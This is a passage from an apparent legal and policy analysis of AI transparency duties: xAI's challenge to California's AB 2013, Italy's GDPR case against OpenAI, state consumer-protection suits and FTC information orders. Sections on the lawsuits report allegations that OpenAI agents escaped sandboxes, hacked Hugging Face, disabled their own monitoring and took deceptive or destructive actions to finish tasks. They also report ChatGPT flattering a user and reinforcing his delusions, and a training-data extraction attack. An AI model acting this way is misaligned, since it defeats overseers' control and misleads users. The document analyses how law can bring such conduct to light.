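AB 2013 has no statement of purpose, and its legislative history could have supported aims other than informing consumers. A state Senate analysis mentioned that documenting training data could help identify and reduce bias. xAI used such passages to argue that California wanted to influence models' output. This was a serious threat to the law because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit had applied strict scrutiny to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Bernal rejected the comparison. He noted that the language about biased data came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute requires developers to report on bias.

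He then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. He was inclined to find that the summaries met *Zauderer*'s conditions, but he thought the case too far removed from misleading advertising. He rejected the suggestion that information about training data is useless to every consumer. Before relying on a model, for instance, someone might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on medical data. But he thought it too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than consumers need. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction required a likelihood.

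The consumer defence limits how much detail the state can safely demand. If the law exists to help people choose a chatbot, requiring a developer to list the virology papers it removed would look excessive under *Central Hudson*, even though a safety researcher would find the list very useful. xAI argues that consumers care how well a model performs, and that only competitors have the expertise to use details about datasets. This overlooks independent researchers, who also have that expertise, but the state cannot easily base its defence on their needs because most of them are not deciding what to buy.

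A summary can also be too general to help a customer. A hospital that wants to know whether a model learned from medical records or from health advice on internet forums can't tell from categories as broad as "public material" and "data from partnerships". Bernal acknowledged that the litigation might show that high-level summaries have "limited utility" for important consumer decisions. xAI could then cite how little information the existing summaries contain, including its own, as evidence against the law.

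Developers posted the first summaries before any court had ruled, so this legal strategy does not explain why the summaries were vague. The words "high-level" and the companies' wish for secrecy are reason enough. The strategy is more likely to matter if the attorney general asks for a fuller summary, because the state would then have to explain how the extra detail helps consumers.

### Where the power to ask ends

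xAI's best argument is that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. It made the case most fully in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the *Stolfi* decision. (An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to the case.) Consumers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, the brief observes, or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. If a fact counts as commercial speech because it might affect a purchase, and informing purchasers is also a good enough reason to compel it, then a state can demand almost anything.

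The Ninth Circuit has said that "consumer curiosity" alone does not justify a disclosure law. That limit helps only if judges can tell curiosity from a real need, and xAI is right that *Stolfi* gives them little guidance. But there is a stronger case for requiring disclosure of training data than of most of xAI's examples. Training data shapes nearly everything a model can do, whereas a banker's working hours reveal little about the quality of the bank's advice. A court could require that kind of close connection to how the product works without exposing every company's internal records to mandatory disclosure.

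xAI also objects that the relaxed tests suit companies that have already chosen to speak. An advertiser can hardly complain about having to add a fact that keeps its advertisement from misleading people, but AB 2013 applies even to a developer that has said nothing about its data. This would be a narrower ground for striking down the law, and it fits the facts of *Zauderer* well. It would also threaten many ordinary product disclosures.

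The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with California. In its brief of 22 July, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that laws promoting accurate information about commercial products deserve a relaxed standard of review. It describes the readers of such information as "both consumers and citizens", a wider audience than the state's case relies on. A group of AI researchers and organisations gave more technical reasons, warning that undisclosed training data can hide illegal material and benchmark contamination (test questions in the training data), according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). None of AB 2013's twelve topics is about benchmarks, so a developer could comply without addressing contamination.

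The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, the weak point xAI had identified. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the Ninth Circuit rules, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

The Supreme Court could change the rules before either court finishes. On 22 June it asked the federal government whether to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) explains that the Court makes this request in only about a dozen cases a term. The request suggests that the justices are seriously considering the case. A ruling against Oregon could remove the wide definition of commercial speech that Bernal relied on.

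### Emissions, risks and safety reports

On 9 November, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions in three categories, called scopes. For a chain of bakeries, Scope 1 would cover the gas its ovens burn, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 indirect emissions elsewhere, such as those from the farms that grow its wheat. SB 261 would require companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

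The court let the state enforce the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. It held that the Scope 3 and risk-report requirements probably violate the First Amendment, and both remain on hold. These results would fit a division between what a company can measure in its own operations and what it has to estimate or predict. A simple division between facts and opinions about risk doesn't explain them, since Scope 3 emissions are quantities too. A bakery can read its gas and electricity meters, but it has to make assumptions about its suppliers' farms, and even more assumptions about how drought will affect its profits.

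An earlier Ninth Circuit case supports the same conclusion. A California law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, and the court blocked it under strict scrutiny because it made businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

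If courts applied such a line to AI, some parts of a safety report would be much easier to require than others. The date of an incident and the number of hours a developer's agents run without supervision are facts the developer can look up. The conclusion that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon is a judgment, and experts may well disagree about it, as they did about glyphosate. An uplift study falls somewhere in between, because it produces a number that depends on which laboratory task the developer chose, how skilled the participants were and how long they had.

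Safety researchers might not miss the judgments much, since most would rather see a study's results than the company's opinion of them. But numbers alone can mislead, as they did in American pollution reporting. A report that a model resisted 99% of attacks would mean little without an account of how skilled the attackers were, and requiring that account starts to compel an opinion.

A law with an explicit safety purpose might have a defence that AB 2013 lacks. Even xAI acknowledges, in a footnote to its Supreme Court brief, that health and safety warnings may fall under the lenient *Zauderer* test because governments have long required them. But a court might not extend that tradition to a 200-page risk assessment, which is very different from a warning label.

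Legislators could also have developers send their assessments to a regulator in confidence. Under *Stolfi*, courts presume strict scrutiny only for direct disclosure to the public, and a developer has less reason to claim a taking if its trade secrets stay confidential. SB 53, California's AI safety law, reduces the takings problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Confidential reporting might not survive a challenge, since the law on risks to children also provided for reports to the attorney general rather than the public. If it did survive, the regulator would see the developer's reasoning about its model's dangers, while outside researchers would have only the published facts.

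## Data protection: Italy's case against OpenAI and the GDPR's information duties

AB 2013 makes a developer state whether its training data contains personal information. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, goes further by giving rights to each person whose information is in the data. It applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

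Every duty in the GDPR depends on whether information relates to an identifiable person. If a nurse in Turin describes her depression to ChatGPT, the conversation is personal data, at least while OpenAI can link it to her account. A finding that a model helps novices grow a virus does not relate to an identifiable person, so the GDPR gives nobody a right to see it.

### Notices, requests, assessments and breach reports

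Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people when it collects their data, whether from them or from another source such as the web. The notice explains why the company uses the data, on what legal ground, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. A developer that has crawled billions of web pages can't write to everyone mentioned on them, but Article 14 lets it publish the information instead if individual notices would take disproportionate effort.

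Article 15 gives you the right to ask what data a company holds about you and to get a copy. The company normally has a month to answer.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The company describes the planned processing, assesses the risks and sets out its safeguards. The assessment is the regulation's closest equivalent to a safety report. The company doesn't have to publish it, but a regulator can demand a copy.

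Articles 33 and 34 cover breaches, such as the theft or accidental exposure of personal data. A company has 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

### Italy's case, from the ban to the annulment

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers. OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's data protection authority within 72 hours and emailed the users who might be affected, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI did not notify Italy's authority, the Garante, which learned of the bug from the press.

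On 30 March the Garante issued an emergency order against the processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. Besides raising the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was training models on their data, had no legal ground for doing so, and did not check users' ages. It also pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI took nine measures. By the end of the month, OpenAI had published a notice about training, linked to it where people could read it before signing up, and added forms for people to object to the use of their data. It also began asking new users for their date of birth. OpenAI chose "legitimate interest" as its legal ground for training. This ground lets a company use data without consent unless people's interests outweigh the company's.

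The ninth measure required OpenAI to run a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, because many of the people in the training data had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two papers. The order required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante first, but it had not done so.

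Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the final decision, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the breach, settle on a legal ground for training before ChatGPT's launch, give adequate notices, check users' ages, or run the first campaign as ordered. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid ground for training and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the law.

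OpenAI argued that it had been informing the public since 2016 through some 170 posts, research papers and other publications. The Garante replied that ordinary people, especially those who did not use ChatGPT, had no reason to look for such documents. This is a sensible reading of a law meant to protect ordinary people, but it means that a developer could publish everything a safety researcher wants and still violate the GDPR, or comply with a notice that tells the researcher almost nothing useful.

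OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The GDPR gives a company with an establishment in the EU a single lead regulator for cross-border cases. The Irish authority had been OpenAI's lead regulator since 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that a case still pending when the company gains a lead regulator must move to that regulator. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will now take up the allegations.

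### What the public learned about GPT-4

The case still revealed facts about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources and that Common Crawl was the primary one. The rest was licensed or produced by OpenAI. OpenAI said it had filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information.

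GPT-4's technical report, published in March 2023, gave no details of how OpenAI built the model's dataset, citing competition and safety. Eight months later, OpenAI disclosed more about the same model when a regulator with the power to fine it asked. This is good evidence that legal duties affect what companies disclose. But the 99% figure is less informative than it looks, because "public" covers nearly everything on the open web, from court records to virology papers.

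OpenAI also explained that it tries to correct false statements about people through further training and, if that fails, blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers. Safety researchers face the same choice between changing what a model has learned and suppressing its output when they deal with dangerous knowledge. The decision does not report how often either method works.

The Garante learned more than the public did. OpenAI gave it internal documents, including an impact assessment first drafted almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, but the decision only summarises them. The published text leaves out some passages, including one on how OpenAI filters data after training. The decision mentions that experts tested GPT-4 for harmful answers before its release, but not what they found.

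A regulator's summaries can also introduce errors. According to the decision, "deduplication" meant that the model learned only from information appearing several times on the web. In machine learning, the word normally means removing repeated copies, which developers do partly because models tend to memorise text they see many times. The mistake could be OpenAI's, the Garante's or the translator's, and outsiders can't tell which without the original documents.

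After the annulment, Garante privacy temporarily removed the decision from its website, though copies remain elsewhere.

### When the model itself contains personal data

At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that its model consisted of strings of numbers rather than a database, and that data "dematerialises" once the company converts it into tokens for training. If that is right, the GDPR would apply to collecting the data but perhaps not to the finished model.

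There was already evidence against this view. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It eventually stopped and began to reproduce passages of its training data, including a real person's contact details.

In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and an insignificant likelihood that a user would obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The developer must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use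 to obtain the data.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous therefore needs evidence. The Board tells authorities to look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether its training methods limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks. In a membership inference attack, a tester tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. In another attack, the tester enters the start of a document and checks whether the model continues it word for word. If the documentation does not support the claim, an authority can find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

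Safety researchers could learn a lot from these tests, because the same methods can detect benchmark questions in the training data or reveal that a model has memorised a dangerous laboratory protocol that the developer thought it had removed. But the GDPR only gives developers a reason to look for personal data, so a developer could run thousands of attacks aimed at phone numbers without trying one aimed at virology. If developers share the results at all, they share them with the regulator. A developer that accepts that its model contains personal data also has no need to run the tests to prove that the model is anonymous.

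### Breaches in Europe and the United States

The opinion might also widen the duty to report breaches. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the weights contain personal data, their theft is arguably a personal data breach. The developer would then have to tell the regulator roughly how many people the breach affected, the likely consequences for them, and what it was doing in response. It would not have to assess what the thief could do with the model.

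US breach laws usually apply to fewer kinds of data than the GDPR does. Every state has one, and California's is fairly typical in listing the combinations of data it covers, such as a name with a Social Security number, or a name with a card number and the code needed to use it. The last four digits of a card number are not enough, so the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, which set off the Italian case, probably did not require a notice in California.

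California, however, makes more of its notices public. Since January 2026, a company has generally had 30 days to inform affected residents. If more than 500 are affected, it must also send a sample notice to the attorney general, who posts it online. The GDPR does not require regulators to publish the reports they receive.

Neither system covers a safety incident as such. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and altered only the developer's own code, the developer would have no personal data breach to report.

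### Explaining automated decisions

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a failed automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, would not properly explain it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and lawyers had long disagreed about how much explanation that requires.

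In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in the case, C-203/22, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in terms the person can understand. A formula or a technical description of every step is not enough. It might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with a higher income.

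Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who weighs the company's interest against the individual's. A country cannot adopt a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. Giving the information to the regulator or judge is a better procedure than the one in *xAI v. Bonta*, where the judge had to consider secrets that xAI described only in general terms.

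The right to an explanation applies mainly to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. As *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains, the Court had already held in *Schufa* that a credit score can be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. A bank that let a general-purpose model reject loan applications would therefore owe the applicants an explanation, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has no similar right.

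The bank could not trace a rejection through the model's billions of parameters, but it could change the applicant's income or address and see whether the model's answer changed. The results would be useful to an evaluator studying bias, though they would cover only one bank's instructions and one type of decision. Exercising the right would not reveal whether the model helps people make weapons.

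### What an access request returns

If the nurse in Turin sends OpenAI an access request, she should receive her account details, her conversations, and records of her logins and payments. OpenAI should also tell her why it uses this data, who receives it, and whether it trains models on her chats.

Finding her in the pre-training data would be much harder, because OpenAI would have to search an enormous body of text for her name, then work out which results refer to her and not to someone else with the same name. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that it is unclear how companies should handle rights of access, correction and deletion once personal data is embedded in a model.

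The privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI answered his access request without disclosing anything about the data it had processed on him or its sources.

Even a complete answer would leave most of the six safety questions open:

| Safety question | What the nurse could learn |
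|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Nothing, because test results are not data about her |
| Behaviour | How the model replied to her |
| Training | Whether OpenAI trains on her chats and, at best, which training texts mention her |
| Safeguards | Possibly whether a filter flagged her messages |
| Internal use | Who receives her data, such as contractors who review chats |
| What has gone wrong | Nothing, unless an incident involved her data |

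The row on behaviour is the most promising. If a thousand volunteers requested their conversations and gave them to a research team, the team could study how the model treats people in distress without the developer's cooperation. The method suits some risks much better than others, because volunteers are not typical users and people planning an attack would be unlikely to take part.

### Privacy as a reason not to disclose

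*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the model used its articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang considered the removal of those details and the protective order enough to protect users. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand over the sample.

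OpenAI had an obvious interest in withholding evidence, but its users' privacy was also a serious concern. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a story can identify someone even without a name. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries for researchers, with numbers in place of usernames. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Conversations are usually more revealing than searches, and they often describe relatives or colleagues who never consented.

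Safety researchers could use such a sample to estimate how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice or encourages a delusion, but the protective order denies them access to it. Without a lawsuit of their own, they have no comparable way to demand conversations, and a developer can refuse their requests on privacy grounds.

Companies sometimes use this argument where it does not apply. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, citing a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

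Researchers can study conversations without exposing them. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, some of them OpenAI staff, used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic so that no researcher had to read them. A developer could likewise let outsiders run their own classifiers and publish only the totals. Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw conversations, but not to withhold a count of how many requests for help with pathogens got past the safeguards.

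### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) says one aim is to reduce legal uncertainty for developers who train models on public data. The proposal would confirm that they can rely on legitimate interest. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still treated the reform's outcome as undecided.

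The proposal would also weaken some of the information duties. Companies could refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which might rule out requests from volunteers who collect conversations for a safety study. Companies would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. OpenAI rated the risk from the March 2023 bug as low, so under the proposed rule it could have argued that it did not have to notify any regulator. The Garante had read about the bug in the news, so it might have opened its investigation anyway.

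## Consumer deception: the state lawsuits against OpenAI

The GDPR lists facts that a company must tell people. American consumer deception law usually lets a company stay silent, but prohibits it from misleading its customers when it speaks. Between June and November 2026, at least eleven US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, and one of their main accusations was that the company had misled people about safety.

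### Statements and silence

To prove deception, a state usually has to show that a company said or omitted something, that this was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. A company that advertises that a child's car seat passed a crash test when it failed meets all three conditions. The state generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A true statement can also be deceptive. If the seat passed one test and failed four, an advertisement that mentioned only the pass would be misleading.

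Complete silence is harder to punish. International Harvester sold petrol tractors that could spray burning fuel over the driver if someone loosened the fuel cap while the tank was hot. The company knew about this for years before it gave owners an effective warning. In 1984 the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, held that its silence was not deceptive. Buyers could assume a tractor was reasonably fit for use, but the accidents were too rare to make that assumption false. This reasoning works poorly for AI safety, because the gravest risks of frontier models may also be improbable.

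The FTC found the company's conduct unfair instead. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness claims can be brought against a company that did not disclose a danger, but they usually come after people have been hurt, and they do not specify which facts developers must publish.

### Florida's complaint

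On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Four of its ten claims rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

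Florida challenges both general and specific statements by OpenAI. The company has called safety "core to our mission" and posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It has advertised ChatGPT as useful for running a 2,000-acre farm and managing people's health, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida argues that these claims were misleading because OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous answers. It also accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

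Some of the alleged internal facts concern how OpenAI tested its safeguards. Florida alleges that the company moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI had also promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI systems, but allegedly gave it only 1% or 2%.

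Very little of this information was new. Florida took most of it from journalism, court testimony and former employees, and claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. The complaint alleges that the week of testing was rushed but does not include the results, so an evaluator cannot learn from it what the tests found or missed.

The suit is more informative about ChatGPT's behaviour. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT, which told him the theory had broken modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures cover one user's conversations and don't measure how common the problem was, but they show what researchers can learn when a user shares a complete record.

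Florida is seeking damages, penalties and an order that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It does not ask the court to make OpenAI publish its evaluations. On 28 September the state also requested a temporary injunction. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as undecided.

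### The October lawsuits

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. As Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, the states rely on their consumer fraud acts and accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Iowa's petition draws on earlier lawsuits by parents, including a couple who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe.

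According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. It also said that "no system can be perfect" and called for industry-wide rules. Texas brought a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman nine days later, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

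Consumer law narrows the focus of these cases. The people harmed are mostly ChatGPT's users, many of them children, or the victims of users, and the disputed statements are mostly advertisements and assurances to families. Florida quotes Altman's fears about AI that could design pathogens or hack computers, but it does so to show that he knew AI was dangerous, and it does not say how well any OpenAI model can do either.

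The states show signs of a wider interest, though. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the October suits also raised the danger of AI agents that hack. By then the states could cite the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal tests.

### California and an attack on a third party

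California's suit of 16 November is about that break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whom xAI is suing over AB 2013, filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco. He sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that allows public officers to have a public nuisance stopped. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road or a river.

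Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its research by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from outside systems. According to Bonta, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

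OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta had served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. The public learned the figure because a state had the power to demand it and then chose to sue.

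A count does not show what went wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI and the state can tell whether the unpublished cases were minor or as serious as the July attack. Bonta says the company refused to give his office details of them all. He says it answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports its spokesperson's response that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified.

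The two complaints address the six safety questions very differently. Everything in this table is an allegation, and some of it may be wrong.

| Safety question | Florida, June | California, November |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Advice on weapons, drugs and self-harm | Finding unknown software flaws and carrying out cyberattacks unaided |
| Behaviour | Flattery and support for delusions | Deceptive and destructive actions to complete tasks |
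| Training | Use of customers' chats by default | Removal of safeguards during training |
| Safeguards | One week of tests for GPT-4o | Sandboxes that agents escaped, and weak monitoring |
| Internal use | Nothing | Experiments with hundreds of agents |
| What has gone wrong | Deaths, shootings and delusions among users | More than 80 losses of control |

California's complaint is a counterexample to the claim that consumer law keeps attention on customers. Much of the complaint concerns models that no customer could use, and it also discusses Hugging Face, which was not a misled ChatGPT subscriber.

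California's suit claims public nuisance as well as deception. To win on deception, the state needs to connect OpenAI's statements about sandboxes to the people who were likely to be misled. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes probably doesn't choose it for the quality of OpenAI's test environments, but a bank about to let OpenAI's agents into its computer systems might care a great deal. The nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because it depends on danger to the public, so it would survive even if OpenAI had said nothing about its testing.

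OpenAI's own statements also helped bring its internal research within reach of deception law. A competitor that ran the same experiments without describing its precautions would have given the state less to call misleading. The law's reach therefore depends partly on what companies choose to say about their work, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

### Whether lawsuits discourage safety reports

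No general American law requires a developer to publish a detailed account of its failures. If it publishes one anyway, the states can attack a reassuring statement in it as false, or use a frank one as evidence that the company knew of a danger.

States have cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Florida cites GPT-4's 2023 technical report, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, as proof that the company had known of the problem for years. It also quotes a 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), writing to OpenAI for a coalition of states, quoted the company's disclosure that it had run a test "without production classifiers used to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". California's complaint, as Boone notes,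 cites OpenAI's report in October that internal agents had been able to disable their own monitoring.

The penalties add to the risk. In Florida a company pays up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Courts can count violations by how often a company repeated the misleading message. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. A cautious lawyer might therefore worry about a system card that millions of people can download.

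Without this risk, however, readers would have little reason to believe safety claims. They cannot inspect OpenAI's sandboxes, so they have more reason to believe a description of them if OpenAI could be penalized for lying. The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, shows how this can work. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing on general text had found 53%. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. Customers comparing detectors can trust the advertised figures somewhat more if sellers expect to have to defend them.

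This protection works best for precise claims. Courts tend to treat vague praise as puffery, which no reasonable person relies on. OpenAI could plausibly defend "core to our mission" that way, but would have more trouble with "safe by default". A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer "robust safeguards" to a statement that a model resisted 99% of attacks by a skilled team over three weeks, which is far more useful to a safety researcher but much easier to prove wrong.

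The clearest evidence of a chilling effect comes from a lawsuit against Nike. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued the company under California's Unfair Competition Law and its false advertising law over its public defence of conditions in its Asian factories. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, so Nike could be held liable if they were false. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public. It settled in 2003, and in 2005 it published a report that named more than 700 factories.

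So the chill was temporary. That may be partly because a 2004 ballot measure stopped people from suing under the law unless they had lost money or property. But state attorneys general kept their powers, and they are the ones suing OpenAI.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence on whether the risk of lawsuits discourages disclosure. It continued to publish after the August letter, releasing a report on the break-in later that month, an account of the disabled monitoring in October and research on supervising capable models in November. It now cites its reports in its defence, which suggests that it sees some legal or public advantage in openness. But more than 50 known incidents remained undisclosed, and fear of lawsuits is one possible reason. Others are that OpenAI was still investigating, wanted to protect the organisations affected, or considered many of the cases trivial.

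These lawsuits cannot have caused the general decline in transparency that Wan and colleagues recorded in 2025, because no state had sued OpenAI by then. Comparing how much OpenAI's competitors say about their internal tests before and after California's suit would be more informative, but that suit began only a few weeks ago.

The chilling argument seems right that deception law gives developers an incentive to disclose less, but the size of that incentive is unproven. The argument also supports mandatory reports as much as it supports leniency. A developer required to publish an account of its incidents cannot reduce its legal risk by publishing nothing, and deception law would still discourage it from lying.

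### The FTC's power to ask

When a company stays silent, the FTC can use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order it to answer questions about its business without accusing it of anything. The agency uses this power mainly for industry studies, whereas an ordinary investigation starts from a suspected violation. The FTC opened one into OpenAI in 2023, asking among other things how the company dealt with false statements about real people.

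On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they create and approve characters, and what they do with personal information. It also asked how they test for harmful effects, particularly on children, before and after release, which is close to what a safety researcher would ask about safeguards. A good answer would describe tests that have not yet appeared in any advertisement or complaint.

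The researcher probably won't see the answer. Companies reply to the FTC, which must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The public typically gets a staff report that describes practices across the industry. The wait for a report varies widely. Orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 led to a report in September 2024, while a study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took a year.

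Character.AI, one of the companion chatbot makers, changed its product much sooner. Seven weeks after the orders, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. Regulators' questions can evidently influence a company before anyone publishes the answers, although Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families.

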